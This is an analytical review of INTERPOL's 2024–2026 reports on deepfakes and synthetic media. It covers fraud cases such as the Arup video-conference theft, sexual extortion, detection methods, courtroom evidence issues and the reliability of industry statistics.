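# INTERPOL's studies of deepfakes and synthetic media, 2024 to 2026

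## The June 2024 report and the crimes it describes

INTERPOL is the international organisation through which police forces in its member countries share information and ask one another for help. It supports national police, but each country carries out its own arrests and prosecutions. Since 2024 INTERPOL has produced three documents on synthetic media, meaning images, video, audio or text wholly or partly generated or manipulated with AI. The first, *Beyond Illusions* (2024), is a background paper. Project SynthWave, an INTERPOL-led programme, completed the other two in early 2026: *Forged Realities*, a study of Southeast Asia, and *False Facades*, a guideline for forensic examiners.

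INTERPOL's Innovation Centre in Singapore is responsible for its work on deepfakes and synthetic media. The Centre has four laboratories, covering responsible AI, cyberspace and new technologies, digital forensics, and foresight. They train officers, publish guidance and sometimes help directly, for instance by examining phones and drones. The Centre's director, Toshinobu Yasuhira, told INTERPOL in 2026 that innovation there "is not about building devices or technologies from scratch" but about connecting experts from police, universities and companies. The Centre can recommend forensic methods but cannot require national laboratories to adopt them.

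An INTERPOL expert group on the metaverse, the idea of shared virtual worlds, inspired a second group on synthetic media, whose members helped write *Beyond Illusions*. DuckDuckGoose, which sells deepfake detection, and IDVerse, which sells identity verification, supplied sample images. Europol, the European Union's police agency, had already published a report on deepfakes, *Facing reality?*, in 2022. INTERPOL intended *Beyond Illusions* as an introduction for officers new to the subject. It contains no INTERPOL crime statistics, and nearly all its cases come from the press.

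### How people make synthetic media

A deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio recording or video that falsely appears to show a real person or event. INTERPOL names three types of model used to make deepfake images and video.

A generative adversarial network consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to tell them apart from real photographs. Whenever the discriminator identifies a fake, the generator adjusts, until the discriminator does little better than chance. INTERPOL associates these networks mainly with digital clones that mimic one person's facial expressions in video.

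Developers build a diffusion model by gradually adding random noise to photographs and training the model to remove it in small steps. The trained model can then start from pure noise and produce a picture of something that never existed, guided by a written description or another image.

An autoencoder compresses a picture of a face into a short numerical code that keeps essentials such as pose and expression, then rebuilds the picture from that code. Many face swaps do the rebuilding with a decoder trained on a different person's face, so that the second person appears with the first one's expression.

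Voice cloning models also learn from examples. They pick up the sounds, rhythm and stress of speech from recordings, and can then produce new sentences in a particular voice. INTERPOL notes that a short sample of the target's speech can be enough. The technical papers it cites for audio date from 2018 to 2021, so its list of methods was probably behind the tools on sale in 2024.

INTERPOL introduces all this by saying that experts believe 90% of online content will be synthetic by 2025. The footnote cites a January 2023 article in the entertainment press about a panel at the CES technology fair. According to RightsTech's *CES* (2023), which summarises the article, the number came from one panellist, Nina Schick, an author and adviser on generative AI, who projected that 90% of content may be "at least in part" AI-generated by 2025. INTERPOL attributes the forecast to "experts", changes "may"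 to "will", and omits "at least in part".

The forecast was far off, at least for text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages carried AI-generated text in August 2026, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The estimate includes AI-edited text as well as fully AI-generated text, and it is corrected for detection software errors. It leaves out images, audio and video, and it measures the share of pages rather than the share of what people view. The share is growing faster each year, so Schick may have been wrong mainly about the date. Still, the forecast for 2025 was one person's guess, which made it a weak basis for police planning.

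### Impersonation by voice and text

In the voice scams INTERPOL describes, a caller sounds like a relative, a friend or a company's customer service agent and presses the victim for money or personal information. In its example, a woman heard what seemed to be her grandson saying he was in jail and needed bail. She had already withdrawn the money when a bank manager intervened. INTERPOL mentions no examination of the call, so the claim that AI produced the voice seems to rest on how convincing it sounded to her. Victims rarely record such calls, so this difficulty is common.

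INTERPOL also expects language models such as ChatGPT to help fraudsters write better phishing messages, which trick people into clicking harmful links or giving up personal details. Clumsy language used to be a warning sign of phishing. The evidence for this is an alert about possible misuse, not a prosecuted case.

### The Hong Kong video conference

In the largest loss in the report, a multinational company lost USD 25.6 million in Hong Kong in January 2024. An employee in the finance department received an email about a confidential transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer at the head office in the United Kingdom. The employee had doubts at first, but then joined a group video conference in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues seemed to be present. The employee then made 15 transfers, totalling about HKD 200 million, to five local bank accounts, and discovered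 the fraud after checking with head office. Fortune (2024) reported that the company began its inquiries about a week after the first contact.

The victim was Arup, a British engineering firm, which confirmed in May 2024 that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. It added that they had not compromised any of its internal systems.

INTERPOL attributes the employee's compliance to "the seamless interaction and seemingly genuine appearance of the deepfake personas". Hong Kong police had given a different account in February 2024, four months before INTERPOL's paper came out. Acting Senior Superintendent Baron Chan told reporters that the fraudsters had recorded the videos in advance and that there was no dialogue with the victim (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). They had worked from video and audio of the executives that was publicly available on YouTube.

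In *LCQ9*, a written answer to the legislature on 26 June 2024, Hong Kong's Secretary for Security repeated that there was "actually no interaction" in the meeting. The fraudster gave instructions, ended the call under a pretext and carried on by instant messaging. The victim recalled in The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million* that the "CFO" spent most of the time giving orders about transfers and then left in a hurry. The group conference was a recording, but police also spoke of one-to-one video calls with Hong Kong staff, which may not have followed the same pattern.

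The Arup fraudsters needed a plausible recording, a senior name, a reason for secrecy and a subordinate who would not interrupt. The case is therefore not evidence that they could hold a live conversation behind several false faces. A single unexpected question to the finance chief might have exposed them. In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, similarly called the crime "technology-enhanced social engineering" and hardly a cyberattack. A smaller fraud in May 2024 worked in a similar way. An employee of a trading company spent nearly 30 minutes in a video conference with a "fake boss" and lost the company nearly HKD 4 million. Police believe the fraudster made the boss's image from altered public videos.

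Police had arrested nobody in the Arup case by early February 2024, and the government said in an answer that June that the case was still under investigation. RTTNews' *Hong Kong-Based Multinational Company Loses $25 Mln In Deepfake Scam* reports six arrests in the case, but this conflicts with the police statement, and the June answer mentions none. The 27 arrests in the Hong Kong government's *LCQ21*, an answer from December 2024, were for a different fraud, in which a syndicate used deepfakes in online dating to draw victims into cryptocurrency investments. No arrest over the Arup transfers or recovery of the money appears to have been made public since.

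American prosecutors have since alleged a much larger scheme of this kind. In November 2026 the US Department of Justice announced charges against three men over the loss of USD 129 million by companies around the world (*Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence*, 2026). ("Super intelligence" is the department's current term for AI.) Police had arrested two of the men in Spain and one in the United Kingdom, and extradition requests are pending. According to Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026), whose headline figure is in Australian dollars, prosecutors allege that between 2024 and 2026 the men impersonated chief executives with deepfake audio or video, and then lawyers from major firms, to persuade employees that a confidential deal needed their help. A hospital system in Missouri lost USD 4.8 million and a British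 financial technology company USD 11.6 million. No court has yet tested the allegations, and neither account connects the men with Arup. If the charges are proven, INTERPOL was right in 2024 to treat the Hong Kong fraud as more than an isolated oddity.

### Identity checks and false documents

INTERPOL places the Arup fraud under the heading of liveness checks, where it does not really belong. A liveness check is the part of an online identity check that tests whether the person in front of the camera is real and is who they claim to be. Banks use liveness checks to meet know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require them to verify a customer's identity before they open an account or handle certain transactions. The most common version asks the user to blink, smile or turn their head. INTERPOL considers this weak because a real-time deepfake copies the movements of the person behind it, so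 that person can simply follow the instructions. Criminals who pass as someone else can open accounts in other people's names and get around a safeguard against money laundering.

The argument is sound, but a video meeting between colleagues involves no such check, and a recording could not have passed one. A better example is another Hong Kong case, in which police arrested nine people in August 2023 on suspicion of using stolen identities and an AI face-swapping program to apply for online loans. The Hong Kong government called it the first detected case involving AI face-swapping. The applications ran from September 2022 to July 2023 and involved HKD 200,000, a thousandth of what Arup lost.

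Hong Kong police were meanwhile advising the public to test a suspicious video caller by asking them to turn their head, which is close to the test INTERPOL distrusts. The two positions can be reconciled, because police want people to watch for distortions as the face moves, whereas an automatic check may confirm little more than the movement. The advice is good against a recording like the one in the Arup case, which cannot respond to a request, but it will help less against a live face swap as the software improves.

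False identity documents are the other way to get past a KYC check. INTERPOL uses the term "synthetic IDs" inconsistently. It first defines them as artificial images of passports, driving licences and similar papers, and says their main purpose is to train fraud detectors without exposing anyone's real documents. Later it uses the same term for false identities that mix a real person's data with invented details. Fraudsters use these identities to obtain credit, claim government benefits or intercept tax refunds, and can do serious damage without any AI.

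The only case in this part of the report probably did not involve AI. A woman whom the immigration authorities knew to be in the country illegally used two false passports and other IDs to live and work there for seven years. She rented a house, opened bank accounts and found a job. INTERPOL calls the papers "synthetic IDs", but its description mentions no AI, and its only source is an article in the *Daily Mail*. The dates also make AI unlikely. She had used the papers for seven years before June 2024, so she had them by 2017, while the study INTERPOL cites on generating ID-card images dates from 2022. Under INTERPOL's own definition of synthetic media, the case does not belong in the report, and without it the report has no documented crime involving an AI-made identity document.

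### Sexual images, extortion and child abuse material

The evidence is firmer for sexual images. INTERPOL warns that people can use AI to create fake explicit pictures of someone without their consent, and that they use these pictures to harass and blackmail victims and ruin their reputations. It cites an investigation in Spain into the circulation of altered photographs of young girls, in which police had identified some of the perpetrators.

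INTERPOL's account of extortion is less clear. It writes that offenders engage with victims until they obtain explicit material, then that deepfakes spare them the need to build any rapport. The second statement describes what AI changes, since a person who has never shared an intimate picture can still become a target. A crude form of this occurred in Hong Kong in November 2024, when more than a hundred people received extortion emails with altered pornographic images. According to the Hong Kong government, none of them lost money. Even there, it is hard to establish how often such attempts occur. In *LCQ11*, an answer from July 2026, the government reported 2,143 blackmail cases between January 2025 and May 2026 but could not tell how many involved AI, because police treat it as a tool and not as a category of crime.

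INTERPOL could already cite court decisions on AI-generated CSAM, meaning child sexual abuse material made or altered with AI. A South Korean court convicted a defendant and held that sexually abusive content includes AI-generated imagery realistic enough to resemble real children. A Quebec court convicted a man of producing abuse videos with deepfake technology. The judge found that such images feed the market for abuse material, complicate police investigations and endanger children whose likenesses offenders could exploit. When police cannot tell whether the child in a picture is real, they don't know whether there is someone to find and protect.

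Alongside the Quebec case, INTERPOL mentions a Purple Notice, an alert that seeks or gives information on criminals' methods. The notice warned member countries about deepfakes in impersonation scams, online sexual blackmail and investment fraud. INTERPOL gives no date, and the notice's subjects suggest it was unrelated to the Quebec prosecution. It shows that INTERPOL already considered the problem serious enough to warn national police through one of its formal channels.

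INTERPOL also reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies joined an initiative led by Thorn, a child-protection organisation, and adopted principles intended to keep their products from generating such material. It dates this to April 2023, but the correct date is almost certainly April 2024, since one of the companies it lists, the French developer Mistral AI, barely existed in April 2023. The error matters a little because the earlier date would place the companies' promise before most of the year in which, by INTERPOL's figures, a US clearing house received about 5,000 reports of AI-generated material.

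### Disinformation and police uses

The report covers disinformation in the least depth. INTERPOL expects convincing false articles, videos and social media posts to mislead the public and waste investigators' time, but it cites no incident in which this happened to a police force. The report gives more attention to the related worry that fabricated evidence will circulate in courts and that defendants will dismiss genuine recordings as fakes.

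INTERPOL also sees advantages for the police. Software could turn a witness's description into a portrait of a suspect. It could give undercover officers scars, tattoos or a backstory for a false identity, and help police stage realistic training scenarios or reconstruct a crime for a public appeal. INTERPOL names no force that had done any of these things and reports no results. The portraits call for particular caution because an image generator supplies every detail of a face, including those the witness never saw, and a sharp picture can suggest more certainty than the witness has.

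## The 2024 report on detection, evidence and what police should do

In *Beyond Illusions*, INTERPOL also explains how examiners might recognise synthetic media and how it could damage evidence. It warns that someone may pass off fabricated material as real, such as a false alibi or an invented crime scene, and so lead a court to convict an innocent person or free a guilty one. Someone may also dismiss a genuine recording as an AI fake, and the advantage they gain from this false claim is called the liar's dividend. INTERPOL cites no court case in which either has happened.

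### The liar's dividend in court

The term "liar's dividend" comes from *Deep Fakes* (2019), an article by the American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron. They pointed out that a person facing an accusation could respond with an altered video, but somebody may expose the forgery. The person can also denounce the genuine recording as a deepfake. This becomes more believable as the public learns how good fakes can be, so the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public". This is awkward for INTERPOL, because much of what it recommends is education. Officers and jurors who learn only that fakes are convincing will find a false denial easier to believe. They also need to know how an examiner can show that a recording is genuine.

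A defence lawyer tried such a denial in March 2022, at the first trial over the attack on the US Capitol. His client, Guy Reffitt, was a member of a far-right militia. According to Michigan Public's *In the first Jan. 6 trial, a jury found Capitol riot defendant* (2022), the lawyer suggested that the prosecution's video could be a deepfake but presented no evidence for this. The jury took less than four hours to find Reffitt guilty on all five counts. Prosecutors also had his text messages, a recorded Zoom meeting, audio that his son had secretly recorded, and testimony from police officers and a former member of the militia.

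Rebecca Delfino, a professor at Loyola Law School, sees the trial as a sign that deepfakes have changed which defences are plausible. The verdict does little to support that view, at least for cases where so much other evidence corroborates the video. A case that rests on a single recording would be more vulnerable to a deepfake defence.

In another Capitol case, a defendant named Doolin objected to a publicly available video. Prosecutors pointed to details that matched surveillance and body-camera footage. According to LexisNexis' *The Other Side Says Your Evidence Is A Deepfake. Now What?*, prosecutors accepted that deepfake technology exists but replied that Doolin's argument "goes to the weight of the video evidence, not its admissibility". On that view, the jury may see the video and decide how much to trust it.

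### Signs that a picture or recording is fake

The simplest method INTERPOL describes for detecting a fake or altered file is to read its metadata, the information stored with the file about its date, the device and any editing. A fake's metadata may list an editing program or lack details that a camera normally records. But apps can strip or damage metadata when people send files, so genuine files can have gaps too. Anyone can also alter metadata without affecting how a video plays. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), an American forensic body, therefore tells examiners in *Best Practices for Digital Video Authentication* not to rely on metadata alone.

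A reverse image search compares a picture with those online. If it finds the original photograph, the alteration is usually obvious. The search won't help if the original was never public or if a model generated the whole picture.

Trained classifiers examine the content itself. Developers show a neural network many real and AI-made examples until it can separate them. It may pick up odd textures, unnatural movement or lips that do not match the words. But it learns the traces left by the generators in its training set, and a new generator may leave different ones. INTERPOL suggests continual training on the latest fakes, which somebody must first collect. According to *Deepfake defense* (2025), social media companies also compress and shrink uploaded videos, which hides the traces that detectors look for. Any list of detection methods dates quickly. Van Lierop, Najdenkoska and colleagues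 analysed more than 400 studies for *Interpol review of detection of AI-generated image and video deepfakes, 2022-2025*, published in June 2026, which covers research from those four years.

Pixel statistics can expose patterns that are too faint or too regular for the eye to notice. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from long ones that describe large areas of light and dark to short ones that describe fine detail. Many generators build a picture by enlarging a small grid of numbers in several steps, which can leave a faint repeating pattern. After the transform, this pattern appears as isolated bright points that ordinary photographs seldom have. INTERPOL does not mention that compression and resizing remove much of this fine detail and can add regular patterns of their own.

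The examiner uses geometry to check shadows and reflections. If a scene has one lamp, a straight line from any point on a shadow through the matching point on the object should lead to the lamp. A generator imitates the look of shadows without necessarily calculating where they would fall, so the lines in a fake may not meet. Real scenes can also look wrong, for instance when there are several lights, so SWGDE warns that such an inconsistency may or may not mean that someone tampered with the file.

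For speech, software measures how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment and condenses the result into numbers called cepstral coefficients. Mel-frequency coefficients represent the low frequencies in more detail, since human hearing separates those best. Linear-frequency coefficients space the frequencies evenly, so they keep more detail at the high end. A classifier then uses the coefficients to judge whether a voice is human or synthetic. Telephone lines often cut off the higher frequencies, which makes detection harder in the phone scams INTERPOL describes.

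### Heartbeats in deepfakes

Each heartbeat slightly changes the skin's colour, because blood absorbs more light than the surrounding tissue. People cannot see the change, but an ordinary video camera can detect it. INTERPOL presents this as a way to catch fake videos and writes that "biological signals remain absent in deepfakes". Its source, *How Do the Hearts of Deep Fakes Beat?* by Ciftci, Demir and Yin (2020), contains a narrower claim.

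The three researchers wrote that the signals were "not yet preserved" in deepfakes and that no generator could make them consistent. But their method depends on signals they did find in fake faces, which they called "fake heart beats". They divided part of the face into 32 squares, recorded how the colour of each changed over 64 frames of video, and trained a neural network to recognise the disturbance that each generator left. In tests on a standard collection of videos, the network correctly identified the source (one of four generators or a real camera) 93.39% of the time. The abstract also gives 97.29% accuracy at detecting fakes, but in the paper's tables this is the share of genuine videos the network accepted as genuine.

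The pulse may not have been the main signal the network detected. When Ciftci and colleagues removed the biological signals in one comparison, accuracy fell only to 88.77%. Sixty-four frames also last only two or three seconds, enough for a few heartbeats. When the researchers tested the network on fakes from generators absent from its training data, it tended to classify them as real.

Contrary evidence existed well before June 2024. *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* (2025), by researchers at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and Humboldt University in Berlin, cites a 2019 study that had found a signal resembling a heart rate in deepfakes. To test this directly, the Berlin researchers filmed twelve people in a studio, measured the heartbeats of some of them with an electrocardiogram, and made hundreds of face swaps. They call the original video, which supplies the movements and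 expressions, the driver.

The driver's pulse carried over into the fakes, though the signal was weaker than in genuine videos. In genuine videos, the heart rate the researchers extracted differed from the measured rate by 1.80 beats a minute on average. In fakes made by two different methods, it differed from the driver's measured rate by 1.85 and 3.24 beats.

The sample was small, the lighting was even and the participants hardly moved. Older public fakes gave erratic results, so Ciftci and colleagues may have been right about the videos they had. The result is also little evidence about people generated entirely from text, since they have no driver to supply a pulse. Still, it refutes INTERPOL's general statement, which also seems inconsistent with the remark elsewhere in the report that physiological signals can be spoofed. An examiner who took a pulse as proof that a video was real could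 certify a face swap as genuine.

Differences in blood flow across the face may still help identify deepfakes. In a preliminary test, the Berlin team's detector based on local blood flow scored 87.4% on a measure of how reliably it ranks fakes as more suspicious than real videos, on which guessing scores 50%.

### What the structure of a file can show

INTERPOL is most confident about file structure analysis, which examines how software assembled a file and ignores what the picture shows. Phones usually save video as MP4, MOV or 3GP files. Each is a container made of blocks called atoms, which are often nested. The "ftyp" atom identifies the file type, "moov" describes the tracks and their timing, and "mdat" holds the pictures and sound.

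*Efficient video integrity analysis through container characterization* (2021) explains that the three formats follow one international standard, which leaves manufacturers wide freedom. Which atoms a file contains, their order and the values inside them therefore depend on the software that wrote it. According to *Authentication and integrity of smartphone videos through multimedia container structure analysis* (2024), these features distinguish phone brands and models, social media platforms and editing programs.

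An examiner compares the questioned file with a sample from the same model of phone. When an editor exports the phone's video, or when software saves a generated one, the program writes a new container with its own arrangement of atoms. A match with the phone's arrangement is good evidence that the file came straight from such a phone, while a mismatch suggests that another program has written it since. Unlike methods that study the pixels, this comparison isn't affected by poor picture quality.

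The method examines a file's structure, so it cannot tell what changed in the video. If one person trims ten seconds off a video and another uses the same editor to replace a face, the two files can have the same structure. INTERPOL acknowledges this limit, but it also writes that the method distinguishes "camera original versus synthetic files". That leaves out genuine video sent through a messaging app, which is neither camera original nor synthetic and which police often receive. A camera original can also show a staged scene, as SWGDE points out, or a deepfake that someone filmed with a phone as it played on a screen.

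### Vendors, courts and explainable tools

Some of the people and companies that helped INTERPOL had products to sell. INTERPOL thanks Brandon Epstein for helping to shape the report's structure and content. He co-founded Medex Forensics, which Magnet Forensics acquired in 2024, according to the note on him in *We're holding AI to a standard to which we've never held humans*. Medex's product, which analyzes file structure, is now part of Magnet Verify, according to Magnet Forensics' *Introducing Magnet Verify*. Sumsub, an identity-verification company, also says it contributed expertise. INTERPOL lists contributors and reviewers without naming their employers or saying who drafted which passage.

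Academic work on containers supports file structure analysis, and none of this makes the method unsound. But readers should have been able to see the connection. Epstein also chairs SWGDE, according to Techno Security's *Brandon Epstein*, so SWGDE's guide is not a fully independent check either.

The passage on admissibility in court cites an article from Medex's website, which Magnet now publishes as *Evaluating the use of AI in digital evidence and courtroom admissibility*. The article ends by recommending the company's own product. INTERPOL also repeats the article's mistaken name for a document from NIST, the American standards agency, calling it "Circular 8312" when it is one of NIST's internal reports.

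In some countries, a witness normally has to confirm that digital evidence is what it appears to be. A program cannot testify, so a person must explain how it reached its result and answer questions about it. That person cannot do so if the program only labels an image "fake". INTERPOL therefore reasonably wants tools that provide reasons and a level of confidence. One technique it lists, class activation mapping, highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the result. This shows the examiner where to look, but the examiner still has to work out why those parts suggest a fake. *Media Forensic Considerations of the Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an academic paper, also treats explainability as a requirement for using deepfake detection in court.

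INTERPOL adds that some courts ask whether experts have tested and published a technique, whether it has a known error rate and standards for its use, and whether scientists widely accept it. These criteria are the Daubert standard, from a 1993 US Supreme Court case, though INTERPOL doesn't name it. INTERPOL writes as if a technique had to meet every condition, but American judges weigh them together.

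A detection program can explain its results clearly and still have a high error rate. It could, for example, point to an odd shadow to justify each result and be wrong in half the cases. One of NIST's four principles is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for, or when it has enough confidence in its result. INTERPOL's summary mentions confidence but omits the design conditions, which matter a great deal when a detector is used on media from an unfamiliar generator.

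Epstein has since argued that critics hold AI to a stricter standard than human investigators, whose error rates nobody has properly measured. The complaint is fair, but it is also a reason to test the investigators. The law firm Kennedys wrote in *86% fake* (2026) that AI detection tools still lacked universally accepted standards and that many methods remained proprietary. INTERPOL reports that the British government has developed a framework for testing commercial detectors under standard procedures. These tests could supply some of the error rates that courts want.

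### The recommendations

INTERPOL recommends that police understand how people make, spread and misuse synthetic media, strengthen their forensic and investigative skills, and cooperate with other countries, companies and universities. It promises to follow new trends and tools, identify methods and standards for authenticating media, assess the criminal threat with outside partners, and train officers.

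None of these recommendations has a priority, deadline, budget or measure of success. A police chief with money for one improvement could not tell from them whether to buy software or train examiners. INTERPOL does not commit to training a set number of officers or finishing the standards by a set date. It also does not advise prosecutors on what to do when a defendant calls a genuine recording fake. INTERPOL could have set dates for its own work, although it cannot set national budgets and some vagueness is understandable in an introductory paper.

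INTERPOL lists its later programme, *Project SynthWave*, as running from March 2025 to February 2026, with the Japanese government as donor. With the Southeast Asia study and the forensic guideline, INTERPOL followed up on at least two of its 2024 promises, on assessing the threat and on forensic methods. The guideline gives much more attention than the 2024 report to provenance, the origin and history of a file.

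## The Southeast Asia study and the size of the threat

For *Forged Realities*, INTERPOL went beyond press reports and asked police in Southeast Asia about their own experience. Nine countries took part in Project SynthWave, the programme behind the study: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Viet Nam. The study is narrower than the "Global Research Study" INTERPOL originally announced. According to INTERPOL's *Project SynthWave PLUS*, a successor to the programme is now meant to do research from a global perspective.

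### How INTERPOL made the study

The research began at a project meeting in April 2025. Over the rest of the year INTERPOL's staff held interviews and online consultations, sent questionnaires and visited member countries. They presented the main findings at a conference in Tokyo in October 2025 and added what they learned there. Police or security ministries in seven countries answered questions online and in writing, and Philippine agencies did so in person. INTERPOL lists no Indonesian agency among these contributors, and its Indonesian cases come from news reports and public statements.

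The study carries no publication date. It gives 5 January 2026 as the access date for most of its online sources, which fits the project's end in February. But the access date for the source of its figures on child sexual abuse material is 31 July 2026, so INTERPOL must have revised the text after the project ended, and the version now online dates from that day at the earliest. Nearly all its evidence is from 2025 or before.

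INTERPOL offers the study openly on its website, although the disclaimer restricts it to law enforcement and requires written permission from INTERPOL's Innovation Centre to pass on any part of it. According to the disclaimer, the content also "does not necessarily reflect the views or policies of INTERPOL" or its member countries, so it is safest to treat the study as the work of a research team rather than an official position.

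### Four threats

The first threat is fraud using synthetic identities, including impersonation, romance scams and attempts to pass KYC checks. In Viet Nam, authorities broke up a ring that had laundered an estimated USD 39 million in seven months by getting AI-generated identities past bank controls. The 2024 paper had no comparable case. In Singapore in 2025, criminals used deepfakes of a multinational's chief executive and a lawyer to persuade an employee to make a payment. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong together recovered more than USD 499,000.

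Criminals also use the faces of politicians and celebrities, whom far more people recognise and trust. Scammers circulated a deepfake of Indonesia's president, Prabowo Subianto, to obtain payments from people in 20 provinces. *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) describes a later case in which a fake prime minister of Singapore joined a Zoom call, thanked the victim for his time and helped defraud him of US$3.8 million.

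INTERPOL's category of non-consensual pornography includes extortion and AI-generated CSAM. In November 2024, when similar emails were sent in Hong Kong, more than 100 public servants in Singapore received threats to release doctored sexual images of them unless each paid USD 50,000. In Indonesia, a university student was accused of making explicit deepfakes from classmates' social media photographs, with at least 37 victims. In Malaysia, a teenage boy was accused of selling such images of his schoolmates. These cases support INTERPOL's view that making this material no longer takes much skill or equipment.

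The evidence on disinformation is thinner. Before Indonesia's 2024 regional elections, the government said it had taken down "probably thousands" of deepfake accounts and items, which suggests it had no exact count. INTERPOL also mentions ten inauthentic websites that Singapore identified in October 2024, but does not show that anyone used AI to make them.

INTERPOL has no regional case of malware made and spread at scale. It concedes that examples are few and calls the threat "nascent", but a few paragraphs later includes it among the "most recurrent" threats. In INTERPOL's ranking of what police mentioned most often, impersonation of public figures came first, followed by impersonation of ordinary people, then identity fraud and deepfake pornography. Malware does not appear in the ranking. The malware threat is a forecast, possibly a good one, and INTERPOL should have kept it separate from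 crimes that police already see.

### Detection tools and training

Singapore's police have the widest choice of detection software. They use AlchemiX, which the government's Home Team Science and Technology Agency developed to examine images, audio and video. They also have another in-house tool and several acquired from outside, some of which inspect metadata and file structure. With one audio detector, the analyst chooses the detection model and sets the score thresholds for rating a recording red, amber or green. Analysts using different settings could therefore give the same recording different colours, so anyone relying on the result needs to know the settings.

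Malaysian police acquired an audio tool that can run on site, which keeps sensitive recordings off outside servers. The Philippine cybercrime centre has a tool that can detect a deepfake video in 30 seconds. INTERPOL gives no error rate for this tool or any other, and a fast result is of little use without one. Agencies that cannot afford such products depend on open-source detectors, which INTERPOL describes as not very accurate or efficient. Even after a correct result, investigators still have to work out who made the file, which agencies told INTERPOL is hard.

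Training is similarly uneven. Some Philippine officers learn to make synthetic media as well as to detect it, and the courses are open to immigration, coastguard and prison staff. Singapore offers basic and advanced courses in video forensics. Most other forces are at an early stage and cover AI, if at all, within general training on digital technology. Gaps in training also affect the statistics, because a front-desk officer who does not recognise a deepfake will probably record the case as ordinary fraud.

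### Few recorded cases

Police in the region have recorded very few crimes involving synthetic media. Laos recorded none in the past year and Cambodia recorded three. The Philippines recorded seven among 10,004 registered cybercrimes, or 0.07%. INTERPOL gives no totals for the other six countries.

INTERPOL gives several reasons why these numbers might be too low. No country has a distinct offence category for synthetic media, so police file cases under general cybercrime or under the resulting harm, such as identity theft or defamation. Victims may not realise that the face or voice was fake. Officers may not understand the technology well enough to register the complaint properly. These explanations are plausible, and the first matches the Hong Kong government's reason for having no count of AI-assisted blackmail.

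The best support for them is INTERPOL's passing mention that the Philippine cybercrime centre's Facebook page receives many reports of deepfake crime from the public. That is hard to reconcile with seven registered cases. Some of the reports presumably concern fake advertisements that cost nobody any money, but it's unlikely that nearly all of them do.

INTERPOL does not consider whether police and the public overestimate the threat. It contrasts the recorded cases with the "perceived scale" and looks only for reasons why the records fall short. But police officers read the same alarming news stories as everyone else, and companies that sell detection software benefit when the problem appears large. Cases could be under-recorded and the threat exaggerated at the same time, and interviews cannot separate the two effects.

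INTERPOL also cites a survey by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance in which 63% of Southeast Asian adults said they had experienced a scam in the previous 12 months. The figure covers scams of every kind. INTERPOL adds that deepfakes make scams more believable and so raise their success rate, but it cites no measurement of this.

### Where the growth figures come from

According to INTERPOL, the global prevalence of deepfakes rose by 245% in 2024, and deepfakes accounted for 7% of all fraud attempts. It credits both numbers to Sumsub, the identity-verification company that contributed to the 2024 paper. Sumsub (2024) published the 245% figure in May 2024 for the rise from the first quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2024, but INTERPOL appears to have applied it to the whole year. Sumsub's next annual report gave a fourfold rise from 2023 to 2024, according to Carrier Management (2024), an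 insurance trade publication, so INTERPOL's apparent error did not exaggerate the company's findings.

The word "prevalence" is the more serious problem. Sumsub counts the deepfakes its own software detects when customers, such as cryptocurrency exchanges and online betting companies, check identities. The count can rise because criminals make more attempts, but also because Sumsub wins more customers, enters a riskier market or improves its detector. In the method note to a later report, Sumsub explains that it uses data from consenting customers and only includes countries where its platform is busy. That is sensible for a company report, but it does not produce a globally representative sample.

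The national figures from early 2024 show how unstable such counts are. Sumsub reported rises of 3,000% in Bulgaria and 1,625% in South Korea, and a fall of 40% in Ireland. Rises that large usually start from a very small number. For example, a country that goes from one detected deepfake to 31 has a 3,000% rise. Sumsub's announcement does not give the counts behind its percentages.

The 7% is a share of fraud attempts, which are a small share of all identity checks. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI and Deepfake-Powered Fraud Skyrockets Amid Identity Fraud Stagnation* reports that Sumsub classed 2.6% of checks as fraudulent in 2024. Together, the two percentages imply that roughly one check in 550 involved a deepfake. At that rate, a bank that receives a million applications would still face about 1,800 deepfakes. But forged documents made up 50% of fraud attempts, about seven times the share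 of deepfakes.

In 2025 the proportion of fraudulent checks fell to 2.2%, while "sophisticated" attempts rose by 180%. Sumsub uses that word for attacks that combine several techniques, such as false identities, social engineering and device tampering. Only some of these attacks involve deepfakes, so the 180% does not measure the growth of deepfakes.

One of the study's two peer reviewers was Nikolai Suhharnikov, Sumsub's head of technical pre-sales. INTERPOL names his employer, an improvement on its 2024 paper, which left out such details. On a page about the partnership, Sumsub lists sharing "proprietary fraud statistics" and influencing forensic standards among the results. The numbers may still be accurate, and a company that screens applicants sees many attempts that never reach the police. But outsiders cannot check proprietary data, and a reviewer from the company that produced the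 data was badly placed to question it.

The two kinds of evidence differ widely for Cambodia. INTERPOL, again using Sumsub's report, writes that Cambodia and Singapore had the second-largest increase in deepfake fraud in 2024, while Cambodian police recorded three cases. Both could be correct, because when software catches a false face during an online application, the company turns the applicant away and often nobody files a complaint.

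The interviews, cases and company data are good evidence that criminals in several Southeast Asian countries use synthetic media, and that police there regard impersonation as the main problem. They cannot establish what share of fraud involves synthetic media, how much money victims lose to such fraud, or how fast it is growing in any one country. To estimate these, investigators would need to check a random sample of fraud files for AI use each year, using the same method.

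### INTERPOL's figures from 2026

INTERPOL published several larger numbers in 2026, in separate assessments of fraud and cybercrime. The fraud assessment, released in March, cited "one estimate" that global losses reached USD 442 billion in 2025. Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* quotes the passage, including INTERPOL's warning that heavy under-reporting makes the cost hard to estimate. The sum covers all financial fraud, with or without AI, so it does not measure how much money criminals obtained with deepfakes.

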